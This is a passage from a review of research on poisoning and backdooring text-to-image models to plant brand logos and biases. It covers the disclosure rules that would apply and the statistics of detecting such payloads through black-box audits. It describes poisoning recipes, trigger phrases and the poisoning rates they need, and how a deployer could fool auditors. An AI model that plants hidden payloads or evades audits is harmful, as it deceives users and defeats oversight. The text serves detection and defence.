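*Token by Token, Compromised* extended the idea to models that produce both pictures and text. The researchers trained such a model to follow a poisoned image with a short sentence that fits the scene and promotes a brand or a political view. The same model could show a user a branded picture and then add a friendly remark about the product. The remark might make the advertising more persuasive, but it would also be easier to recognise as advertising than a branded cup on a desk.

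### A visible logo that fits the request

A logo is easier to identify than a gloomy mood or a shift in the share of female professors. A viewer can name the company, search for other examples and complain. But a Starbucks cup looks natural in a picture of coffee, as does a Tesla badge on an electric car, so the user may notice the logo without wondering how it got there.

Vice and colleagues call their attacks imperceptible, but they didn't ask any viewers. Their evidence is that images from other prompts stayed normal and that triggered images still showed the product or its brand. CLIP recognised the product or brand in roughly 75% to 83% of images with the clean models and 87% to 99% with the backdoored models. Everyday captions often mention a drink as one object among many, so the rise may mean that the backdoor moved the product into the foreground, which users might notice. Someone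 who wanted a cluttered desk and got a large Starbucks cup with a desk behind it might well be annoyed.

Repeated appearances of the brand can also give the attack away. The shallow attack on Stable Diffusion had a rate of 88%. If the pictures were independent, all four in a set would show the brand about 60% of the time ($0.88^4 \approx 0.60$), compared with about once in 2,500 sets at the clean model's rate of 14%. The real contrast is smaller, because even a clean model produces a famous brand more often for some prompts than for others. Vice and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept a lower rate to avoid notice. If the brand appeared in 30% of pictures, all four would show it less than 1% of the time.

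Detection also depends on who sees the images. An office worker who needs a picture for a slide may not mind the logo, but the owner of an independent café can't put a Starbucks cup on a menu and will see the problem the first time. Rival companies have the strongest motive to count how often each brand appears, and the money to do it properly.

None of these studies tested whether the images lead people to buy anything. Vice and colleagues wrote that such attacks could change how people feel about a brand, consciously or subconsciously, but they measured only the images.

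### When the deployer is the attacker

The deployer in the burger scenario is paid to keep the backdoor, whereas in most of the attacks described so far the deployer is a victim who would remove it if they knew about it. A paid deployer doesn't need to sneak a poisoned file past anyone, and may not need to modify the model at all, because its own software handles each prompt before the model does.

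A deployer that inserts the brand placement itself can undermine any audit it controls. If an auditor asks for the model's weights, the deployer can hand over unmodified files and carry out the placement in the tokenizer. If the auditor asks for a clean model as a baseline, the deployer can supply one that already favours the brand, so the comparison will show no difference. The deployer can also switch the placement off for the auditor's account. Standard quality scores won't reveal the placement either, even if the deployer reports them truthfully.

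User complaints also lose much of their value because the company receiving them caused the problem, whereas it would want to find the cause if an outsider had planted a violent image. An independent auditor should therefore test the public service through ordinary accounts and ask for the prompt-handling code as well as the weights. Sales contracts and internal messages could reveal more than either, but the deployer is unlikely to volunteer them.

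### Disclosure rules in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising formats, the FTC (2015) explained that an advertisement is deceptive if consumers can't readily identify it as one. Not every paid appearance of a brand needs a label, because an omission is deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect people's choices about the product or its advertising.

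In a guide for businesses, FTC staff work through several cases that resemble a planted logo:

| Paid placement | Is disclosure needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A resort's photo in a magazine's article on beautiful places | Likely yes | The photo looks like part of the article |
| A brand of drink that characters consume in a video game | No | The game makes no objective claims about the drink, and players are unlikely to care why it appears |
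| A close-up of a wood stain's label in an expert's home-improvement video | Yes | Viewers would take it as the expert's recommendation |

A Starbucks cup on a generated desk is most like the drink in the game, so a company could argue that it needs no advertising label. That argument is much weaker if a user asks a chatbot to show a good pair of running shoes and gets a picture of a sponsor's shoes, because the picture then works as a recommendation.

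FTC staff were stricter in a 2023 post about generative AI, writing that any output should clearly separate organic from paid material and that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering them towards a product. Both texts are non-binding staff guidance.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which companies that secretly distort their AI systems' output could be deceiving consumers. It mainly targets ideological distortion, but according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", which could include advertising, and a disclosure buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The comment period ended on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

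### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The main consumer rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state applies through its own laws. Under Article 7, a business misleads consumers if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice when that intent isn't already apparent from the context. As in the United States, the omission has to matter, which under the directive means it must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise have made.

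A separate blacklist covers practices that are unfair whatever their effect. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product for payment without making the payment clear. A paid logo in a news site's illustration might qualify if the site knew about the payment. It is much less certain that a user's privately generated picture counts as editorial content in the media.

Leaving the work to the deployer doesn't free the brand's owner of responsibility for the advertisement, and the deployer is responsible too. The European Union (2026) counts anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf as a trader. FTC staff likewise expect everyone who helps create or present such advertising to make sure it doesn't mislead.

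The European Commission wants to replace the directive with the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which it announced on 11 November in *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the substance of the directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty new obligations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the directive still applies.

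### How ChatGPT labels its advertising

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes conventional, disclosed advertising. In February the company began showing advertisements to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and by August it had expanded to several other countries, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI chooses advertisements that suit the conversation, labels them and displays them separately from the answer. It promises that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The announcement doesn't mention generated images.

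In June, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had replaced its "Sponsored" label at the top left with "Ad" on the right. The FTC staff guide lists "Ad" among the terms people are likely to understand, but warns that readers are less likely to notice a label to the right of an advertisement.

Another weakness of a label beside a generated image is that it disappears when the user downloads the picture and puts it in a brochure. FTC staff advise advertisers to keep disclosures in place when others republish an advertisement, and to put them on the image itself if people look there first. Few users would want a picture with "Ad" written across it, so a deployer that wanted to sell space inside its images would be tempted to leave the label out.

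### Could anyone prove a hidden placement?

A regulator would need to show that the brand appears because of a commercial arrangement. By generating thousands of pictures with the public service, it could establish that McDonald's appears in 70% of burger images, but the company running the service could blame its training data. Rates of 14% to 22% in old open models without a backdoor wouldn't refute that, because generators differ widely in the biases they learn from their data. A sudden jump in the rate with no new version of the model would be harder to blame on training data.

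Even proof of tampering wouldn't prove that the brand's owner paid for it. An outsider could have planted the logo in a model that the deployer downloaded, and a rival could have done it to embarrass the brand. A contract, a payment or a witness would be much stronger evidence of the owner's involvement than even a large number of images.

The EU directive makes part of the task easier because it requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. Competitors can have a right to bring a case, which helps if a rival burger chain is the first to count the logos. Authorities can also demand evidence for a company's factual claims. These could include a public promise that nobody pays for brands to appear in the service's images, but not a logo alone, which makes no factual claim.

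## Brand placement without a trigger

A model can learn to put a logo into its pictures whatever the prompt is. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, CVPR 2025) demonstrated this. The attacker only publishes pictures and waits for other people to train a model on them, whereas Vice and colleagues had to alter the generator's own files to plant their fast-food brands.

### A pattern that no caption explains

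Jang and colleagues first fine-tuned the image generator SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and artistic styles, with captions that didn't mention the toy. When they then prompted the model for ordinary scenes, such as a campfire, the toy appeared in every picture they show.

Every training picture contained the toy and no caption mentioned it, so the model made the fewest errors by predicting a toy for every caption. Naseh and colleagues planted their skin-colour bias in much the same way, but their poisoned captions all shared two words, so the model linked the bias mainly to those words. When a pattern recurs under unrelated captions, the model doesn't link it to any particular word.

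A model that learned its training data perfectly would draw a logo, for prompts containing a word $w$, at the rate

$$P(\text{logo} \mid w) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with the logo and } w}{\text{number of pictures with } w}.$$

If a quarter of the pictures contain the logo, spread evenly over all subjects, the rate is 25% for every word. If the logo appears only in pictures with one rare word, the rate can be close to 100% for that word and close to zero for the rest. Real models don't learn their data perfectly, but the formula helps explain the results below.

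Early versions of Stable Diffusion accidentally learned the watermark of the picture agency Getty Images and sometimes drew it. Getty sued the developer, Stability AI. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London quotes the technical experts for both sides, who agreed that the model had probably been trained on many different watermarked pictures with different captions. If the watermark had appeared only on copies of one picture, they explained, the model would have memorised the whole picture, not just the mark.

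One user who asked for a photo of two girls hugging also got a Getty watermark. The watermark of iStock, which Getty owns, appeared very often when the prompt included "vector art", presumably because many iStock pictures had that phrase in their captions.

### Hiding a logo in a dataset

Jang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company owner wants publicity for a new logo. The attacker takes an attractive collection of pictures, blends the logo into them and uploads them to a site where people share training data. Someone downloads the collection to improve a model or teach it a style, and the model then adds the logo to new pictures.

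The logo goes where one could plausibly appear, such as the front of a backpack, and matches the colours and style of the surrounding picture. In one tarot card, the logo of the chip company NVIDIA became part of a crown. The captions stay the same. The poisoned pictures matched them almost exactly as well as the originals did, so the caption check that failed to detect planted demographic bias fails here too.

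The researchers poisoned two collections, one of 3,000 pictures from a public set of Midjourney images and the other a tarot deck of 78 cards that people use to teach a model the deck's style. The main results are averages over eight invented logos, which could not have been in the model's training data or familiar to the people in the tests. The researchers also used six real logos that SDXL couldn't draw before the attack.

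Models trained on the poisoned pictures worked almost as well as models trained on the originals. With the poisoned Midjourney pictures, the similarity between generated images and their prompts was 0.313, compared with 0.314 for the original pictures. With the tarot deck, style similarity was 0.872, compared with 0.880.

### How often the logo appeared

Jang and colleagues measured the logo inclusion rate by generating 100 images from new prompts that didn't mention a logo. A program located everything that looked like a logo and compared it with the planted one. They also tried two triggers. The first was a stock phrase that many users add to get a sharper picture, and the researchers put it only in the captions of poisoned images. The second was the word "backpack", and for this they put the logo only in pictures of backpacks.

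| Share of pictures poisoned | No trigger, Midjourney set | No trigger, tarot deck | Stock phrase, Midjourney set | "Backpack", Midjourney set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | not reported | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not reported | not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | not reported | not reported |
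| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% | not reported | not reported |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared about half as often in the new images as in the training pictures, or slightly less. With the stock phrase, poisoning only 5% of the pictures produced the same rate as poisoning all of them without it. The formula above predicts this, because in both cases nearly every training picture that matched the user's prompt contained the logo. Hardly any clean captions included the phrase, so a prompt containing it matched mostly poisoned pictures.

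The stock phrase is also a convenient trigger for an advertiser because users already type it often. To them, the logo would seem to appear whatever the subject of the picture.

The rates depend on the program that detects the logos. The researchers showed people the planted logo and then some images in which the program had found it, and people agreed in 85% of cases. If the other 15% were false alarms and the program missed nothing, the true rate would be about 38% rather than 45%. But the program also misses some heavily stylised logos, and nobody checked the images in which it found none, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 45%. Jang and colleagues don't give a rate for a clean model, which would have shown how often the program detects an invented logo that isn't there. They mention that yellow circles can pass for the yellow emoji in Hugging Face's logo.

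### Other generators and an independent test

The attack doesn't depend on one generator, because the logo is visibly present in the training pictures. With all the pictures poisoned, Jang and colleagues measured these rates:

| Generator | Midjourney set | Tarot deck |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.63% | 44.88% |
| SDXL | 45.00% | 39.68% |
| FLUX | 23.88% | 33.88% |

They warn against ranking the generators by these numbers, since the models differ in design and image resolution. FLUX had the lowest rates but, in their view, blended the logo into the picture more clearly and naturally. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), a study of how to remove brands from generated images, similarly observes that the original Stable Diffusion often struggles to draw a coherent logo, while SDXL and FLUX can draw one precisely. A more capable generator therefore produces more effective advertising,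 even if it shows the logo less often.

Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) had much less success with the method in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, where they used it on FLUX as a comparison for their own attack. They tried three famous logos and three custom patterns as payloads. Only the Apple and McDonald's logos appeared, and only rarely. Sun and colleagues suspect that the clean model would occasionally have drawn these two anyway.

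This result doesn't refute the original one. Sun and colleagues wanted marks too faint for people to notice, whereas the original attack is meant to produce visible logos. They also say little about how they adapted the method. Still, the only outside test in a published comparison gave a rate close to zero, so the original rates need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### Spread to later models

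People often train new models on generated pictures, some of which may contain a planted logo. Jang and colleagues simulated this by training a second model on unfiltered images from a poisoned model. They ran four trials, apparently with different logos.

| Trial | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

In the first three trials the second model kept more than 80% of the first one's rate, but in the fourth it kept less than 40%. A logo that starts out weak may therefore disappear after a few generations of models. The trials also favoured the attacker, because all the training pictures came from the poisoned model. Pictures collected from the web would include many from other sources, which would lower the share with the logo.

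The 43% is higher than the main results would suggest. Judging by the 25.63% in the earlier table, a model trained on a set in which 51% of the pictures contain the logo should produce it in about a quarter of new images. The researchers attribute the difference to the logos they used. If so, some logos are much easier to plant than others, and an average over eight of them is a poor estimate for any single brand.

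Payloads can also spread when users combine models. Chen and colleagues found that payloads hidden in add-on files survived more than five rounds of merging with other files.

The attack by Sun and colleagues uses a poisoned image generator that can cause a second, untampered model to display a brand's logo. The generator draws the logo so faintly that people tend to miss it. If the user later uploads the picture to an image editor and asks for a related object, the editor may draw the logo clearly. In one example, a picture of sushi contained a nearly invisible McDonald's logo. When the user asked the editor to move the scene to a sushi restaurant, it gave the restaurant a McDonald's sign.

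The generator drew the hidden mark in 84% of its images on average. Among pictures edited by commercial models from Google and OpenAI, a successfully drawn mark raised the share containing the target by about 40 percentage points, as judged by 30 volunteers.

The attack worked much better when the user's request suited the brand. In a preliminary test, the researchers put a faint Mercedes-Benz logo directly into pictures. The logo appeared in 45% of the edited pictures when the user asked for a car, but in only 3% when the user asked for a laptop. A victim would probably blame the editor, even though it works as its maker intended.

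### Would a curator reject the poisoned pictures?

The people who choose training data are the most likely to stop the original attack. Jang and colleagues asked reviewers to take this role. Each reviewer saw 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures in mixed order, one at a time, and decided whether each was suitable for training. The researchers had warned them that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures.

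The reviewers marked at most 1.5% of the poisoned pictures as manipulated, about the same rate as for the originals. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, flagged about 6% of the poisoned pictures, close to its false-alarm rate on the originals. Both caught far more when the researchers simply pasted the logo at a random place, so the reviewers were evidently paying attention.

All 25 poisoned pictures in a batch contained the same unfamiliar logo. Reviewers saw it in half of their pictures and still accepted nearly all of those pictures, despite having been warned about manipulation. This is probably because the task was to judge each picture separately. A logo on a bag is normal, and nothing in the task encouraged reviewers to remember it.

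The test favoured the attacker in its choice of pictures. The researchers left out pictures in which the logo looked unrealistic, and they preferred complex pictures to plain ones, in which a logo is easier to notice.

### Would a user notice the logo?

The 85% agreement in the detector test shows that most people can find the logo in a generated image when they know what it looks like. Nobody has tested whether unsuspecting users, who don't know what the logo looks like, would notice it or find it strange.

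The Getty watermarks are some evidence that users notice such marks. Some users complained on Reddit, and others wrote to Getty. One told Stability that it had happened before, and another asked whether pictures with an iStock watermark were legal to use. But the Getty watermark is a grey banner with a company's name on it, which looks wrong on any picture that is supposed to be new, while an invented emblem on a backpack looks like part of the backpack.

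Repetition is more likely to expose the logo. If a model adds it to 45% of pictures, the user will see it often, on subjects that may have nothing in common. The same emblem on a backpack, a boat and a coffee mug is harder to explain than a Starbucks logo that appears only on coffee cups. At a rate of 10%, the user might never connect the cases.

### Checking many pictures together

Checking pictures one at a time fails because the sign of poisoning is one unfamiliar logo repeated across many unrelated pictures. A curator has to compare several pictures to notice it.

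If a share $r$ of the pictures contains the logo, a random batch of $n$ pictures contains it at least twice with probability

$$1 - (1-r)^n - n\,r\,(1-r)^{n-1}.$$

If a quarter of the pictures are poisoned, the chance of a repeat is about 26% in a batch of four and 98% in a batch of twenty. If 5% are poisoned, as in the attacks with a trigger, the chance is only about 26% in a batch of twenty, and the curator needs about a hundred pictures to raise it to 96%. This kind of check can work only if the batch contains a repeat, and the curator still has to spot it.

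Jang and colleagues tried the idea with GPT-4o. When they kept earlier pictures in the conversation, the model recognised the logo in later pictures after spotting it in one. When they joined four pictures into a single image, it often found the logo but missed it in some of the poisoned pictures. They show a few examples and give no detection rate, so this is a promising idea but not yet a tested defence. They also found that it takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process many pictures at once.

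A less laborious check seems possible. The researchers' program first finds everything that looks like a logo and only then compares it with the planted one. A curator who doesn't know the planted logo could compare these items with each other and look at the largest groups. Some groups would be harmless, since street photographs contain plenty of Coca-Cola signs and many illustrators sign their work. A tarot deck would be harder still to check, because its cards share borders, numerals and symbols by design. The curator would have to judge each group, but that is much less work than judging every picture.

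Cleaning the data can work well once the curator knows the mark. In February 2023 a researcher at Stability wrote in an internal chat that a model in training still produced clear watermarks, which he expected because they were "in half of the data". Staff then removed watermarked pictures before the release of SDXL. The High Court of Justice found that users of the released model no longer got watermarks in normal use. Getty's side made 2,600 deliberate attempts to produce watermarks with SDXL and another late version and got none, although a separate set of experiments produced four. The experts agreed that even the best filter leaves some watermarked pictures in the data.

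### How practical is the attack?

Jang and colleagues call data poisoning a practical alternative to attacks that need access to the model. Their claim is convincing with regard to access, but their trigger-free attack requires poisoning a very large share of the training data. The lowest share in the logo experiments was 25%, which produced the logo in only 10% to 14% of images. Naseh and colleagues measured a planted bias with only 0.2% of the pictures poisoned, but they used a trigger.

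A high share is realistic if the victim trains only on the attacker's collection. This is most plausible for small style collections like the tarot deck, since an attacker who publishes the whole deck controls all of the data. But someone who trains on 78 pictures may well look at each of them, possibly side by side on one screen, and that kind of check is the most likely to expose the logo.

People seldom inspect large collections closely, but they often mix them with others, which dilutes the poisoned pictures. If someone added the 3,000 poisoned pictures to 297,000 clean ones, the poisoned share would fall to 1%. If the logo still appeared about half as often as in the training data, it would show up in one image out of 200, too rarely to be of much use to an advertiser. Nobody has tested an attack without a trigger at shares this low.

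The Getty case shows that a generator trained on pictures from across the web can learn to reproduce a mark. Before the first public release of Stable Diffusion, a Stability employee reported a watermark in roughly one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. But Getty's websites display hundreds of millions of watermarked items, and a company with a new logo has no comparable collection.

With a trigger, the attack needs far fewer poisoned images. The 5% results are the stronger evidence for a practical threat because the attacker can leave most of a collection untouched. The logo then appears only for prompts that contain the trigger, but the phrase used in the test is so common that this may be most prompts.

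### Is a payload without a trigger a backdoor?

By the usual definition, brand placement without a trigger isn't a backdoor, because the model's output for ordinary prompts differs from the clean model's. Huang and colleagues' mood bias isn't one for the same reason. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), a paper on copyright protection, also requires normal output when the trigger is absent.

"Data poisoning with a trigger-free payload" is a clumsier name than "backdoor" for brand placement without a trigger, but it is more accurate. The attack counts as a backdoor only if every prompt is treated as triggered, and by that standard any model with a deliberately planted behaviour would be backdoored. The word would then no longer separate hidden behaviour from behaviour that anyone can observe. Jang and colleagues use the term loosely. They contrast their method with backdoor attacks in the introduction,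 then report the results under the heading "Backdoor attack effectiveness". The versions with the stock phrase and the backpack are ordinary backdoors.

Any varied set of prompts will reveal a trigger-free payload to an auditor, because the payload doesn't depend on a rare word. It therefore has to be something viewers won't find suspicious, such as a logo that looks natural on a backpack, rather than a violent scene. The researchers warn that someone could plant hate symbols in the same way, but a recognisable symbol would probably draw complaints within days. They also suggest a harmless use, in which artists put a discreet mark in their pictures to show later that someone trained a model on them.

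The boundary between attacks with and without a trigger isn't perfectly sharp, since a backdoor can also affect prompts that lack its trigger. The black-and-white backdoor that Chen and Zhu studied changed the results of some prompts without the trigger. That was a side effect, whereas brand placement without a trigger is meant to change the results of ordinary prompts.

### Do unnoticed logos make people like a brand?

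The attack is worth an advertiser's money only if the logos influence people. Jang and colleagues rely on the mere-exposure effect, the finding that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. They cite work by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, including an experiment in which people came to prefer shapes they couldn't recognise. They didn't measure how much people liked the logos used in their own study.

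In *BRAND*, a database of ratings, people liked familiar logos more than unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't show why. People may like a logo because they have seen it often, or see it often because they buy products they like. Successful companies can also afford both good products and a lot of advertising, which could make their logos both liked and familiar.

Experiments give a better answer, and the one closest to product placement is discouraging for the attacker. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* (Yagi and Inoue, 2018) used real advertisements that showed a cosmetic product next to an attractive woman. Participants saw eight advertisements eight times each, for half a second each time. They then rated either the whole advertisement or one part of it, along with material they hadn't seen before. The effect size in the table is the average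 difference in ratings between seen and new items, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

| What participants rated | Instruction while viewing | Effect size | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole advertisement | Look at the advertisement | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| The woman | Look at the advertisement | 0.57 | below 0.01 |
| The product | Look at the advertisement | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The product | Look at the product | 0.68 | below 0.01 |

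Repetition made people like the advertisement and the woman more, but it made them like the product more only if the researchers had told them to pay attention to it. Each analysis included only 24 to 38 people, so it could have missed a weak effect on liking for the product without that instruction. But this effect was significantly smaller than both the effect for the woman and the effect for the product when people attended to it. A planted logo is usually less prominent in the picture than these products were.

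Inattention might even hurt the brand. Yagi and Inoue cite research on "distractor devaluation", in which people rated things they had ignored lower than things they had never seen. But they also cite studies in which repeated banner and television advertisements, which weren't hidden, improved attitudes towards the advertised brand.

Images that people don't consciously see may have no effect. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) kept images out of awareness by showing one eye flashing patterns that suppress what the other eye sees. Exposure increased liking only when participants were aware of the image. This contradicts earlier claims that exposure increases liking without awareness, and it seriously weakens the idea that logos nobody notices can work as advertising.

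"Unnoticed" can mean, however, that a user doesn't see the emblem on a backpack, or that they see it but don't suspect anyone put it there. The experiments don't rule out an effect in the second case, and the emblem may get enough attention to have one if the backpack is the main subject. An emblem on a distant wall probably won't. The attacker therefore has to make the logo prominent enough for people to look at it, which also makes it easier for them to remember when it appears again on a boat.

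A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have some people use a poisoned generator and others a clean one for a few weeks, then ask everyone to rate the planted logo among other unfamiliar ones. Afterwards, they could ask whether anyone had noticed the logo.

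## Finding a payload by sampling a model's images

A backdoor is harder to find than a logo that appears without a trigger, because the auditor has to find the trigger first. Many auditors can only send prompts and look at the images (black-box access) because the model runs on someone else's servers.

How much work such an audit takes depends mainly on what the auditor already knows. After a user's complaint, the auditor may know both the trigger and the payload and only has to confirm the link. An auditor who is worried about a particular harm, such as a skew in the skin colour of generated doctors, knows what to count but not which words trigger it. In a routine check of a downloaded model, the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

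### Trigger and payload known

If the auditor knows what to type and what to count, ten images can be enough. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, prompts with "doctor" and "reading" produced a dark-skinned doctor in 18.2% of the clean model's images and 80.8% of the backdoored model's. If the images are independent, the chance of at least $k$ such doctors in $n$ images is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i},$$

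where $r$ is the model's rate. Suppose the auditor generates ten images and raises an alarm at five or more. A clean model then causes a false alarm about 2% of the time, and the backdoored model causes an alarm over 99% of the time.

The ten images should come from ten different prompts, because both rates are averages over varied prompts and the rate for a single prompt can be quite different.

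### Only the payload known

Suppose an auditor suspects a skew in skin colour and guesses that the trigger is a noun and a verb. A list of 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs gives a million pairs, so testing each pair with ten images requires ten million images. At three seconds per image, this would take one graphics card almost a year, or a hundred cards three or four days. A large company could run this search for one attribute, but it would be out of reach for a volunteer.

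About 22,000 clean pairs would also cause false alarms. The auditor can retest the flagged pairs with ten new images each. After three such rounds, less than one false alarm would remain on average, and the retests would add about 2% to the number of images. But this calculation assumes a clean rate of 18.2% for every pair. Real rates vary between pairs, and measuring each one on a clean model would double the number of images. The search also fails if the trigger includes a third word or one that isn't on the lists.

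Leakage makes the search much cheaper. "Doctor" alone raised the share of dark-skinned doctors from 16.6% to 33.9%, so the auditor can start with single words. If $p_0$ is the clean rate and $p_1$ the backdoored one, the number of images needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The value $z_\alpha$ sets how far above the clean rate a result must lie to count as an alarm, and $z_\beta$ adds enough images to make an alarm likely if the backdoor is there. $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection (the test's power). The numerator is then $1.645 \times 0.372 + 0.842 \times 0.473 \approx 1.01$. Dividing by the gap of 0.173 and squaring gives about 35 images.

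With a 5% false-alarm rate per word, testing 1,000 clean words would produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.005% per word. That raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.89 and the sample to about 114 images per word, or 114,000 in all. Once "doctor" causes an alarm, the auditor can pair it with each of the 1,000 verbs. Twenty images per pair should be enough to tell 80.8% from 33.9%, so the whole search takes about 134,000 images instead of ten million.

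Both figures, 35 and 114, assume that the auditor knows the clean rate and which attribute to count. The result also depends heavily on how much the payload leaks, as the same formula shows for other payloads in the study:

| Single word and payload | Rise in points | Images if testing one word | Images per word if testing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor": dark-skinned doctor | 17.3 | 35 | 114 |
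| "president": bald, red tie | 10.1 | 61 | 196 |
| "Chinese": older person | 10.5 | 128 | 453 |
| "Einstein": top hat | 5.6 | 169 | 565 |
| "president": yellow wall | 1.0 | about 9,800 | about 35,000 |

For the yellow wall, testing 1,000 words one at a time would take 35 million images, more than testing every pair. Harmless fine-tuning could also shift a rate by one percentage point, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

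### Neither known

An auditor who doesn't know the payload has to check many attributes, but this takes fewer images than checking many words because the same images can be checked for every attribute. Checking 100 attributes for each of 1,000 words means 100,000 tests. With the stricter correction this requires, detecting the doctor backdoor would take about 165 images per word instead of 114. An unknown trigger is therefore a much bigger obstacle than an unknown payload, as long as the payload is on the auditor's list and the clean rates are available.

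These calculations support Naseh and colleagues' pessimism about unknown biases only when the payload barely leaks or is something nobody would think to list. Sampling a modest number of images can reveal a common attribute tied to a leaky word.

### Vision-language models as judges

Auditors use vision-language models to count attributes because looking through 165,000 images by hand is tedious. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, the LLaVA judge's labels matched human labels on 97.6% of 500 images for skin colour and 90.4% for the top hat. These percentages, combined with the totals, show what kinds of error it made.

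For skin colour, LLaVA missed 10 of the 445 images that people had labelled as showing the payload and wrongly counted 2 of the other 55. For the hat, it missed 24 of 367 and wrongly counted 24 of the other 133, a false-alarm rate of 18%. The false-alarm rate must have been lower on the clean model's images, because LLaVA found a top hat in only 6.9% of them. The backdoored model may have produced many ambiguous hats that people and LLaVA labelled differently.

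If a judge misses a share $m$ of real cases and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the others, it turns a true rate $r$ into

$$r_{\text{measured}} = f + r\,(1 - m - f).$$

When $m$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-m-f$, which is about 0.94 for skin colour and 0.75 for the hat. The number of images needed is roughly proportional to $1/(1-m-f)^2$, so the auditor needs about 13% more images for skin colour and 75% more for the hat.

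Errors that differ between the two models are more dangerous because they can create a false gap or hide a real one. An auditor should therefore have people label a sample from each model, not just the suspect one.

The yes-or-no questions are also limited because someone has to choose them in advance. A judge asked whether the person is female will not report a yellow wall or the mood bias that Huang and colleagues planted.

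### Searching for biases nobody has named

Several methods use a model to identify possible biases. Cai and colleagues use a vision-language model, whose accuracy rose from 68.1% with three images to 78.6% with five and 91.6% with ten. Of the kinds of bias, it was least accurate on facial features such as a moustache, at 73.0%.

In their supplement, Cai and colleagues publish the instructions to that vision-language model, which state that the images "must contain biases". The detector was therefore instructed to find a bias, and its accuracy does not measure how often it would flag a clean model. The supplement sets the default threshold for reporting an attribute at 30 percentage points above the expected rate, but the main paper sets it at 60. With the lower threshold, and the clean model's rate as the expected rate, the detector could report five of the six payloads that Naseh and colleagues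 planted, compared with one at the higher threshold.

Other tools propose biases from the prompt's text before anyone has seen an image. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) suggests that such tools can miss biases that people find by looking at the images. In its study, experts explored images from Stable Diffusion 3 and noted many features that seemed to be associated with women. Most of these associations disappeared in newly generated images, and only long hair, dark skin and bright colours clearly remained. An auditor who browses for oddities should also confirm each one on new images, because any large collection contains accidental patterns.

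*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for prompts as well. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the image generator produces 15 images for each. The program keeps the five prompts with the most uniform images, has the language model write two variations of each, and adds five new random prompts. Repeating this process for 25 rounds takes about 5,600 images.

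To measure uniformity without naming an attribute, the language model also writes 15 more specific versions of each prompt, such as different kinds of nurse for "a nurse". CLIP then measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between version $i$ and picture $j$. The score is

$$B = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{average of all } S_{ij}},$$

where $Q$ takes a value near the bottom of the list (here the fourth lowest of 15). The first term is low if some versions have no matching picture, and the second is low if some pictures match no version. A low score therefore means a strong bias.

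The method found that FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass and drew only male scientists. People's comparisons of pictures for 40 pairs of prompts correlated well with the method's score (0.71). The method can also find biases that text-based tools miss. For a prompt about a person holding a hot dog, one such tool, OpenBias, generated questions about the person's sex and age, although the pictures showed no person.

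Cohen and colleagues tested only ordinary models. A search for uniform pictures could easily miss a planted bias. With "doctor" and "reading" in the prompt, about four fifths of the doctors had similar skin colour in both the clean and the backdoored model's pictures, but the backdoor changed which skin colour was in the majority. The result for "professor" alone is even more misleading, because the backdoor brought the sexes closer to balance, so a fairness audit would probably rate the backdoored model as better.

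The search procedure may still be useful because it works with any score. An auditor with a clean model could search for the prompts on which it differs most from the suspect model. Leakage would guide this search. For example, "doctor" would show a moderate difference, so the search would keep it and try variations such as "a doctor reading". This wouldn't work for a payload that barely leaks, such as the yellow wall.

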